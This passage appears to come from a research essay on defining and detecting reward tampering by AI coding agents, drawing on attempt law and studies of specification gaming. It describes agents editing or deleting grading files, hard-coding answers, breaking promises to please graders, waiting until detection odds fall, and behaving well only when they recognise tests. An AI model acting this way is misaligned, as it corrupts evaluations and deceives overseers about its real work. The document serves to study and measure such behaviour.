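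In the blocked attempt described earlier, the agent left the bug in place and replaced the failing check, but the grader restored the original file. If the agent believed the grader would use the edited file, the case matches Shivpuri's. The edit was an attempt even though it could never have worked, because on the facts as the agent believed them, it would have earned a reward for a program that still had the bug. If the agent knew the grader would restore the file and only wanted to skip a slow check while it worked on the bug, the same edit would not be an attempt.

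A decoy grading file, which researchers plant to see whether an agent will change it, is like the bolster in the bed. An agent that edits the decoy, believing it to be the real grader, has attempted to tamper. If it recognises the decoy and edits it anyway, it is not trying to obtain an unearned reward by that edit, whatever else it may be doing.

California's requirement of present ability would separate two kinds of failure. An agent that edits a copy of the test file in the wrong folder, when it could have edited the real one, is like Kong, who had the means but aimed at the wrong spot. An agent that tries to edit a locked file is more like someone with an unloaded gun, who lacks present ability. The English Act and the Model Penal Code would treat both as attempts, because neither requires the ability to succeed. In terms of the four-factor product introduced earlier, their definitions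 depend on a, the attempt itself, and not on s, its chance of taking effect.

A redundant edit is the most complicated case, because whether it counts as an attempt depends on what the agent believed about its own repair. The repair is correct, so the agent deserves the reward. But if the agent thought the repair was wrong and changed the check to hide this, the edit is an attempt under the rule in Shivpuri's case, as when a man takes his own umbrella believing it is someone else's.

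If the agent was unsure of its repair and changed the check as insurance, it had a conditional purpose, which was to get the reward even if the repair turned out to be wrong. Under the Model Penal Code's general rule, this purpose still counts, because a wrong repair is the situation in which the reward would be undeserved. Scalia could reply that the agent hoped its repair was right and therefore did not intend an unearned reward. But the agent's case is worse than the carjackers' in one respect, because the agent had already replaced the check, while the carjackers had not fired a shot.

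If the agent was certain that its repair was correct, it did not intend to obtain an unearned reward. It may have thought the check was faulty, like some of those in Gomez's tasks. Under a simpler rule that agents must never change their tests, however, all three agents would have committed the completed offence, and nobody would need to know what they believed. Gomez's act-based definition has this advantage, but it also counts edits with innocent explanations.

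Reading the grader's code comes earlier in the sequence. Under the Model Penal Code, it could count as scouting the scene of the crime, but only if it strongly corroborates a criminal purpose. It usually does not, because programmers read tests to find out what a program should do. A coding agent that opens them, like the man with the pipe and matches, may have an innocent reason. That becomes less likely if the agent then looks for the line that records the reward and checks whether it can write to that file. An English court would probably still call this merely preparatory.

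The last agent repairs the bug honestly and only waits. It would edit the tests if it could, but it cannot, and it does not check whether that has changed. None of the legal tests in the table makes this an attempt, because even the first-act test requires an act. The Model Penal Code's example of lying in wait is different, because a person who hides near a victim's house has acted by going there to commit the crime. The closest equivalent would be an agent that repeatedly checks whether the test file has become writable. Criminal law has no settled answer to whether a fixed policy of tampering at the first opportunity could itself count as an attempt, because people do not have fixed policies.

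### Where the comparison breaks down

Criminal law waits until a late stage to count conduct as an attempt, partly to protect people's freedom. Many people have criminal intentions that they never carry out, and the Law Reform Commission objects that a first-act test would punish them for conduct far from any harm. It adds that police could not enforce such a broad law consistently, and that selective enforcement invites corruption. Neither objection applies with much force to an evaluator who notes that an agent searched for the grader. A false alarm may waste engineers' time or delay a useful system, but it does not send an innocent person to prison. An evaluator can therefore record preparation that a court would ignore.

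For a similar reason, a forecast can use much weaker evidence than a conviction. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, *Attempt*, require the state to prove each element beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant's step must show a firm criminal purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of agents are disposed to tamper, that these agents look for the grader's code on 80% of tasks, and that other agents do so on 40%. An agent that looks for the code on one task then has an 18% chance of being disposed to tamper, up from 10%. That is too weak for a conviction, but it might be a good reason to run more tests. If the agent looked on five out of five tasks, and each task were independent evidence, the chance would rise to 78%. In practice, several runs of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower.

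The law of attempt can also exclude acts that an evaluator should count. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its instructions forbid it to delete temporary files, and it secretly deletes some to save time. Like Taaffe, it has broken only an imaginary rule. The deletion is not tampering, and a court would acquit. But the evaluator has learned that the agent was willing to break a rule it believed was real and to hide the violation, which helps predict how it would treat real rules.

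A court is also concerned with the person who acted, while an evaluator may want to know about a successor that does not exist yet. To convict someone of attempt, a prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant would succeed with better tools. That may be the main question for an evaluator making a forecast, and showing that an agent's act meets the legal definition of an attempt would not answer it.

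The evaluator's task is easier than the jury's in one way. Scalia complained that juries would have to guess what a carjacker would have done if a driver had refused to hand over the keys, because nobody can repeat the robbery with a different driver. But researchers can often restart a coding agent from just before it edited the test file, change whether its repair works or whether the file is locked, and see what it does.

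## Agents that would tamper but have had no opportunity

Latent tampering means that an agent would tamper if a particular kind of opportunity arose. For example, a researcher who restarts a coding agent with the test file unlocked is checking whether the agent would change the file if it could.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may tamper in one run and not in the next. It is therefore better to treat "would tamper" as a rate, the share of opportunities of kind K in which the agent attempts to tamper. This rate is the factor a in the four-factor product, measured over K. An agent that has had no opportunities will have a clean record whether it would always tamper or never would.

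### Ability, incentive and planning

The ability to tamper is different from the disposition to tamper, though people often confuse them. Most coding agents can edit a test file, but an agent with that ability may never use it to tamper. An agent that garbles every edit lacks the ability but may still try whenever it gets the chance.

A disposition to tamper is also different from an objective that rewards tampering, because an agent won't act on that incentive if it never works out that the grader reads the test file. The disposition can exist without the incentive too. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the randomly audited models replaced the grader on easy problems, where they gained nothing by it.

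Latent tampering also does not require a plan to wait. If someone asks one of those LeetCode models to write a poem, it has no grader to replace. It is still disposed to replace one on the next programming problem, but nothing suggests that it is thinking about that problem while writing the poem.

### The treacherous turn

Some agents may pass up an opportunity because they expect a better one. The classic account is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI system cooperates with people, and cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning and pursues its own goals. Bostrom worried that developers who tested the system while it was weak would see it become safer as it became more intelligent, and would wrongly expect that trend to continue.

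The Alignment Forum's article *Treacherous Turn* describes two thresholds past which a system may no longer benefit from cooperating. The system reaches one when it can take what it wants by force instead of trading for it, and the other when it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

In *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, Stuart Armstrong reduced the idea to a small game to avoid loaded words such as "autonomy" and "intentionality". An agent, L, moves around a grid and is rewarded with hearts. A shopkeeper, S, wants crystals placed in a nearby hole and has a machine that produces hearts, so S can reward L for each delivery. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the supervisor also punishes dangerous behaviour.

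In this game, hearts are the observed reward, and L is supposed to earn them by delivering crystals. While L depends on S to run the machine, delivering crystals is the best way to get hearts, so r̂ and ṙ agree. L wants hearts throughout, and if it became able to take over the machine, it would no longer need crystals to get them.

An agent willing to tamper may wait until the risk of being caught is low enough. Suppose, for illustration, that tampering today would gain an agent 1 unit, and that its overseers would catch it with probability c. If caught, it would lose a later opportunity worth 1,000 units, which has a 10% chance of arising. The expected loss from tampering today is then c × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100c. If c is 20%, the expected loss is 20 units and the agent behaves well. If the agent gets better at hiding and c falls below 1%, the expected loss falls below 1 unit and the agent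 tampers, even though its aims have not changed.

An agent has reason to behave well now and tamper later only if it cares about what happens after the current task. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives three prerequisites for a model to behave well in training as part of a longer plan. The model must understand its own situation, have goals that extend beyond the current episode, and conclude that earning reward now will serve those goals. Evidence that an agent would tamper if it could is therefore not yet evidence that it is waiting for an opportunity.

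Waiting also makes the disposition to tamper harder to detect. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would leave a writable test file alone, so it is not a latent tamperer relative to opportunities of that kind. To expose it, a researcher would have to offer an opportunity that looked worth taking, and offering a real one would be reckless.

### Fragile glasses

Philosophers have long used a fragile glass as an example of a disposition. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. "Fragile" seems to mean "would break if dropped", but this definition can fail in two ways. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it would survive a fall. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. A tough glass wired to a device that makes it brittle the moment it starts to fall would break if dropped, though it isn't fragile now.

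An instruction not to cheat can act like the foam. The agent has an opportunity to tamper and would have taken it, but the instruction stops it. A researcher who wants to know about the disposition has to remove the instruction and run the test again. (Locking the test file is more like leaving the glass on the shelf, because it takes away the opportunity.)

Some experiments retrain a model to find out what it would do. Like the brittle-making device, the retraining may create the disposition that the researchers then report.

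It is harder to tell whether safety training removes a model's disposition to tamper or only covers it. The model could stop tampering in the standard test either way, just as toughened glass and fragile glass in packing can both survive the same drop. To find out which happened, the developer has to vary the model's surroundings.

### Which opportunities should count

If we keep removing masks and varying the surroundings, we will eventually find a condition under which almost any agent would tamper. For example, someone could search for a string of characters that makes the agent type the necessary commands. If K includes every possible opportunity, nearly every agent is a latent tamperer, so the label is uninformative.

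It is fairly clear that K should leave out conditions that replace the agent with a different one, such as retraining it to tamper, and cases where the user permits the edit. The second exclusion is in line with the Model Penal Code's rule on conditional purposes.

K is still far too broad. One way to narrow it is to weight each opportunity by how often it will arise in deployment. This is the natural choice for estimating how many false scores an agent will produce. Rare opportunities still add up, since a system that does a million tasks a day will meet a one-in-10,000 opportunity about 100 times a day. But nobody knows these frequencies in advance, and they are hardest to estimate for the opportunities a waiting agent would want, which may never have occurred before.

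Another way is to restrict K to ordinary use, meaning every situation, however rare, that users and developers could create without trying to make the agent tamper. K then includes situations with a writable test file or a grader's password left in a log. It also includes hard tasks, even if the usual benchmark has none. Hard tasks matter because, as Rogero reports, Thaman found that models that do not hack standard tasks may resume hacking on harder variants.

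K could also contain whatever an adversary can find with a given budget of time and attempts. This limit doesn't rely on a researcher's idea of what is ordinary, and it is the right one if attackers will have access to the system. But the result depends on the adversary as much as on the agent. An agent that tampers only when a carefully constructed prompt steers it into tampering is gullible, a different fault that needs a different remedy.

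| Situation in which an agent tampers | Likely in deployment | Ordinary use | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug, writable test file | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Grader's password in a log, once in a billion tasks | Barely counts | Counts | Counts if found |
| Meaningless string that triggers the edit | Barely counts | Does not count | Counts if found |

The definition is probably best limited to opportunities that arise in ordinary use, because this picks out tampering that nobody asked for or provoked. Weighting those opportunities by likelihood can then help estimate the expected damage. Adversarial search is useful for finding cases, as long as someone then checks whether an ordinary user could have produced them.

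### Whether a fixed policy is already an attempt

Developers often deploy a system that no longer learns. Its policy is static, so its response to every situation is fixed in advance, at least as a set of probabilities. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, suggests that such a system is arguably committed to acting in a particular way in the future, and that if this conduct is illegal, a criminal attempt may already have taken place.

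Yet just before this, Ashton says that a plan is not enough for an attempt and that the person must carry out some of its actions. Ashton also requires action for intent, so someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket does not intend to win the lottery until they buy one.

The developer deploys the agent, so deployment is not the act by the agent that an attempt to tamper requires. The agent does act once it is running, but answering a question about train times is not a step towards editing a test file. Its fixed policy therefore amounts at most to an intention to tamper.

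In many cases, it is doubtful that the agent even intends to tamper. Ashton defines "ulterior intent", an intent to do something later, by two conditions. The agent must foresee a situation in which it would intend the result, and it must be committed now to acting in that situation. An agent that is waiting for a chance to tamper meets both conditions. An agent that has never considered a writable test file does not foresee that situation, and its fixed policy commits it to tampering only in the sense that it would tamper if it encountered such a file.

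Following the legal scholar Child, Ashton also lets the definition cover any situation the agent can foresee, however unlikely. Without a limit on K, an agent with enough foresight could be guilty of many attempts on the day of its release. Ashton compares this result to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report* and warns that it might have unexpected consequences.

Ashton also discusses a court case about a fixed policy that lay dormant for months before taking effect. B2C2, a trading firm, had an algorithm that dealt on a cryptocurrency exchange run by a company called Quoine. Its programmer had set a "deep price" for the algorithm to use if it had no market data. Nine months later, an error in Quoine's software cut off the exchange's data, and the algorithm traded at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 knew about. The Singapore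 Court of Appeal treated the programs as deterministic and took the relevant state of mind to be the programmer's when writing the code. This was a contract dispute, so it does not settle anything about attempts, and Ashton notes that the answer might differ for a system that learns its own behaviour.

Ashton also points out that a commitment to future conduct might be easier to prove in an algorithm with a static policy than in a person, because investigators can examine how the algorithm works.

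### Planted opportunities

The most direct way to measure an agent's disposition to tamper is to create an opportunity and see whether the agent takes it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight such settings, five of which do not involve coding.

In one test, the model has to complete a set of tasks described in separate files, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will loosely check whether every task has an answer in the right format. A model counts as gaming the task if it makes up an answer that passes the check and doesn't mention the missing description. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, found that only the format mattered, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

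Most of these settings test gaming, not tampering, because the model leaves the scoring process alone. The customer service setting comes closer. The model is supposed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and a model that wants high ratings can leave out the link when the customer is angry. It then controls which ratings anyone records. The researchers score this by subtracting how often the model omits the link for a friendly customer from how often it omits it for a hostile one. If it omits the link 10% of the time for friendly customers and 30% for hostile ones, its score is 20%. This comparison deals with innocent forgetfulness without anyone having to judge a single run. (Negative differences count as zero, so chance alone can give an honest model a slightly positive score.)

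Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. In each of four pairs of open models, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its tasks more often than the first in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

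Part of that increase may come from the newer models being more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that the earlier models had trouble making progress in some of the more complicated settings, which made gaming impossible there. They tried to limit this problem by choosing exploits that take little skill, but they may therefore miss a capable model's more elaborate methods.

They also tried two changes to the prompt that can suppress gaming without removing the model's disposition to game. One lets the model give up on a task it cannot do, and the other tells it not to exploit specific features of its environment. Both reduced gaming substantially, but neither eliminated it. A developer who tested only with these prompts would get a fair estimate of gaming in deployments that keep them, but would underestimate it in deployments that don't.

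### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A planted opportunity tests the agent only in the setting the researcher chose. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones appears to prevent this wider misbehaviour.

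Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a language model judge the answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in the coding examples, 25.0% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of the answers were still misaligned under that prompt.

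The trigger does not have to involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone who was bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python prompt, which was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

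A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model behaved well when it had no system prompt. But it still gave misaligned answers under innocent prompts, including one that described it as truth-seeking. In a separate experiment, even a prompt that meant the opposite of the training instruction could trigger the bad behaviour.

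None of these models tampered with a reward, and most of the tests consisted of questions and answers. The models also do not appear to have been waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The lesson for latent tampering is that a result from one kind of situation may not hold in others. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency and a tendency tied to particular cues, and that the remedies mostly reduce the general one, which would leave the model prone to misbehave when those cues appear.

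The triggers also raise a problem for limiting K to ordinary use. A request for a Python string or a question about a fishing trip is ordinary use, but a developer who had not seen the bad training data would have no reason to test either. Ordinary use may therefore be the right limit in principle but still include more situations than anyone can check.

The experiments used small-scale fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from training closer to what laboratories do. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave further safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

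### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also look for a cause of the disposition without planting an opportunity to tamper. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they call this dependence reward-seeking. Behaviour alone cannot normally reveal it, because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer agree.

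The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain programming style and the users preferred the alternative, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system responded to the preferences, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used that style.

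An earlier version failed because it changed the preference of only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Stating opposite preferences for two authorities removes this ambiguity.

If R is the rate at which a copy shows feature f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, the measure is

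Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure from flattening out when a feature is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. How much they favored one authority over another changed much less when neither was the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

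They also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
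|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those runs would think it reliable. In one run of the other condition, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure, then broke its promise because a grader would be running unit tests. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

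A model that uses double quotation marks to please a grader is seeking reward, but it has not tampered with the grader. The method detects something closer to an objective that tampering would serve. But Højmark and colleagues also tested two models known to tamper. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the unit-test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that edits tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the difference between each tampering model and its original appeared in a simple choice of programming style.

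In the same results, the Kimi model that edits tests scored 15, less than half as much as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, so the measure cannot rank different models. Højmark and colleagues had warned against this comparison because their documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company. The method is more useful for following one model through training, where a sudden rise in its score could be a sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend.

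Other reasons for caution are that the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but for the model trained to please the user, it put the grader slightly ahead on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to that model's training than to the method. The documents may also have changed the models unintentionally, like the device that makes the glass brittle, although this would not easily explain why the late checkpoint responded so differently from the early one.

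### Tests that find nothing

Suppose a developer plants 300 opportunities to tamper and the agent takes none. If the runs are independent and the opportunities are typical of K, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent's attempt rate over K is below about 1%. This is much stronger evidence than a clean record on tasks that offered no opportunity. It is less reassuring for a widely used system, since a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 attempts in a million opportunities.

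The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues describe models that did not. When a prompt set a grader's preference against the users', one model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. In both cases the model was trying to please whoever was scoring it, and it gave the answer one would hope for from an honest model.

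Suppose the agent recognises a fraction q of the tests and never tampers in those. The developer then observes an attempt rate of a(1 − q), so the upper limit that 300 clean runs set on a rises from 1% to 1%/(1 − q). The limit is 2% if the agent recognises half the tests and 20% if it recognises 95% of them. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no limit.

Researchers can try to estimate q by looking for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

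Teaching a model about its grader through documents is appealing largely because it avoids putting a suspicious conflict in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues searched their results and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned, but they expect that more capable models might notice the change in their beliefs and hide their preferences. They say that if they found no reward-seeking in a new model with this method, they could not be sure whether the model lacked it or the documents had failed to teach it about the grader.

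A clean result from tests that the agent recognises supports the narrower conclusion that the agent behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. A developer can use this by checking deployed systems often enough to keep that belief true. The result gives no assurance about how the agent behaves when it can tell that nobody is checking.

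## Telling an attempt from an accident

The most serious objection to counting tampering attempts is that the researcher has to decide what each act was for. A researcher can at least point to a gap between observed and true reward when there is one. If the two are equal, the only evidence may be a log showing that the agent changed a test file, which agents do for many reasons.

### Innocent reasons for changing a test file

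The agent may have misread its instructions. The prompt in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiments named the function run_tests(), and a model could take this as a request to write it. For two other loopholes, the prompt showed the model the test function and asked the model to return it with the answer. The model sometimes left it out, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether the omission was deliberate. They eventually added a reward for including the function.

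Debugging can also look like tampering. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the testing script after a run failed. In its written reasoning, the model blamed the script's handling of input and output. Its final program was correct and also worked with the original script. But the edit had also removed the time limit on the tests, so the researchers classed the run as reward hacking.

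Some edits are habits from training. Gemini deleted the testing script in five other runs (six by another count in the paper), each time after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. They call the deletions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because they did not improve the agent's score.

Early in reinforcement learning, an agent may act at random to find out what its actions do. Ashton doubts that such an agent intends the results, since it is exploring to discover them. This doubt applies less to a language model that has finished training. It still chooses partly at random, but training has shaped the probabilities, so frequent edits reflect something it has learned.

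Finally, the tests may be wrong. Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* have tests that reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. An agent that changes such a test to accept every correct answer may be doing what the user would want.

### Definitions that do not depend on success

A definition of intention is useful here only if it applies to acts that achieved nothing. Ashton's definition of direct intent does. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

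- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the act could cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it.

Ashton calls the second half of the last condition "implicit aim". None of the conditions requires the act to work, or even to be likely to. Only the agent's own belief counts, as in Shivpuri's case. In one of Ashton's examples, a bomber who unknowingly bought a fake bomb therefore has the same intention as if it were real.

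A blocked edit has the same structure. Suppose a coding agent leaves the bug in place and replaces the failing check. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the grader will use the edited file, but the grader always restores the original. The agent could have left the file alone, can infer whether its program will pass, and expected the edit to make a pass more likely. It therefore intended a false pass. If it had known that the grader restores the file, it would not have expected the edit to help, so it would not have met the third condition.

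Implicit aim is meant for cases where nobody can see what the agent wants. Ashton compares it to the way courts reason about someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But it also counts some side effects as directly intended. Suppose the agent wants only to skip a slow check and doesn't care about its score, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the edit will produce a false pass. Leaving the file alone would have made a false pass less likely, so by implicit aim the agent directly intended one. Ashton's separate category for side effects, oblique intent, requires them to be almost certain. The false pass is too uncertain to count as obliquely intended, yet it counts as directly intended, which is supposed to be the stricter standard. To separate debugging from tampering, a researcher would have to ignore implicit aim and show what the agent actually wanted.

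Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat blame and intention separately. To find how blameworthy an act a is for an outcome φ, they compare it with each alternative a′. They start with how much more likely the act made the outcome:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly:

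blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an act, such as effort or danger, and a larger N makes cost matter less. Discounting for cost explains why we don't blame a man who could have saved someone only by giving up his own life. The final score is the highest result among all the alternatives.

For the blocked edit, let φ be a pass for the broken program. The agent thought this had an 80% chance with the edit and, we assume, no chance without it, so δ is 0.8. Leaving the file alone takes no more effort than editing it, so δ is not discounted for effort, however hard an honest repair would have been. The agent's blameworthiness is therefore 0.8, even though the edit had no effect.

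This result depends on using the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the probability the agent should have had, so that a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings can still be blamed. This is sensible for carelessness, such as when an agent deletes a grading file without reading the note about what it is, but odd for a blocked edit. Suppose the agent skipped a page of documentation where it would have learned that the grader restores the file. A well-informed agent would have put the chance of a false pass at zero, so the blameworthiness falls from 0.8 to zero, even though the agent expected to cheat.

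Blameworthiness also doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death on this measure, even though they meant to save the five. An agent that edits a test to save time gets the same score of 0.8 as one that wants a false pass, if both have the same beliefs about the grader.

Their definition of intention deals with this by holding the outcome fixed at what the act would have produced, whatever the agent does instead. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent was acting to affect that outcome. If an alternative becomes as good only when several outcomes are held fixed together, the agent intended to affect all of them, as long as none could be left out.

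Suppose the agent values a pass at 1 and the effort of making the edit at −0.05. Editing is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, and leaving the file alone is worth 0. If the recorded reward would be the same either way, leaving the file alone would be worth 0.8, and the agent would have no reason to edit. It therefore edited to affect its reward. Now suppose a different agent cares only about time and values skipping the slow check at 0.3. Editing is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 to this agent. It would still edit if the reward were already settled, so it wasn't editing to affect its reward.

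An agent may want both the reward and the time saving, in which case editing the file is worth 1.05. Leaving the file alone is worth 0.8 if only the reward is settled and 0.3 if only the time saving is settled, so the agent would still edit in either case. Leaving the file alone becomes the better choice only when both are settled, which raises its worth to 1.1. The agent therefore intended to affect both, and its edit still counts as tampering even though it also wanted to speed up its work.

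The next table applies the definitions to three agents that make the same edit, which the grader then discards. Observed and true reward are both zero in every row.

| What the agent believes and wants | Directly intends a false pass (Ashton) | Blameworthiness | Intends to affect the reward (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance the edit counts; wants the pass | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
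| 80% chance the edit counts; wants only to save time | Yes, by implicit aim | 0.8 | No |
| Knows the grader restores the file; wants to save time | No | 0 | No |

Every column depends on what the agent believed about the grader, and the last also depends on how much it valued each outcome, but researchers can't simply look up a language model's beliefs and values in its weights. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility. They let the researcher choose which alternatives to compare when judging intention, and that choice can change the judgement. Ashton is hopeful that investigators can read an algorithm's estimates from its internals, but concedes that some reinforcement-learning agents never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

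Researchers can run the imagined comparison as an experiment. They could restart the agent just before the edit, tell it that a pass has already been recorded, and see whether it still edits the file. They could also speed up the slow check, which would remove the innocent reason for the edit.

One result from Li and colleagues comes close to such an experiment. On the easiest problems, their randomly audited models nearly always wrote correct programs but still replaced the grader, although doing so could hardly change their reward. They may have been unsure of their programs and replaced it as a precaution. Otherwise, the tampering looks more like a habit learned from reward than an intention to affect it. A strict test of intention could therefore miss tampering by the agents in which training has made it most automatic.

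### Evidence about purpose

Wong and colleagues tried to rule out confusion by changing the prompt. One version explained how run_tests() handles a failed test, and another made clear that defining the function would override the evaluation. The model still learned to hack in a single run of each. They also point out that the model almost never defined the function before training. If the prompt were confusing, it should have confused the untrained model too.

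That argument is good but incomplete, because training can also reinforce a misreading. A model that wrote its own run_tests() by mistake would have received the same reward as one that wrote it to cheat. The model's behavior under the prompt that explains the override is better evidence, because that prompt includes a description of what the override will do.

Li and colleagues describe their attempt label as an observable property, "not a measure of intent". That label is enough for their comparison. Late in training, with the same prompts, almost no responses had the label under targeted audits, while most did under random ones. Innocent misreadings could not plausibly explain such a difference, even if nobody can tell the purpose of any single response.

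In the 2026 revision of *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests, a check for changed test files, and language-model judges, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. They ran three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) on 145 problems with sound tests and identified only five hacks in the 435 runs. Four involved hard-coded answers, and in the fifth Gemini changed the testing script.

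| Method | Runs flagged | Hacks among them | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Check for changed test files | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Checking programs against hidden tests applies the outcome definition by flagging any program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Four of the nine flagged programs were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more used heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The method missed three hacks. Two failed even the visible tests, and the third was Gemini's edit, which came with a correct program.

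The file check found every change to a test file, but five of its six flags were for Gemini's deletions. Engineers could remove those false alarms by ignoring deletions that follow a successful final test. The sixth flag was for the edit that Gemini's reasoning described as a repair.

The judges seem to have done better. Over all 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, including those with faulty tests, GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed two of 12 real hacks. On the problems with sound tests, it had one false positive and missed no hacks. But it saw only the problem and the final program, and neither agent ever changed a test file. The results therefore show that a language model can recognise hard-coded answers in short programs, but not that it can tell an attempt to tamper from debugging.

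When real hacks are rare, false accusations can also outnumber correct ones. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's study of GPT-5 found hacks in 18 of 789 runs and measured the same miss rate for a GPT-5 judge, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. At those rates, a judge would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs, so about 70% of its accusations would be false.

An agent's written reasoning can show that an exploit was deliberate when the final program does not. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with shortcuts, such as answers stored in a folder the task never mentions. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, usually that the exploit was efficient or practical. One agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speed-up without it having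 to make the code much faster.

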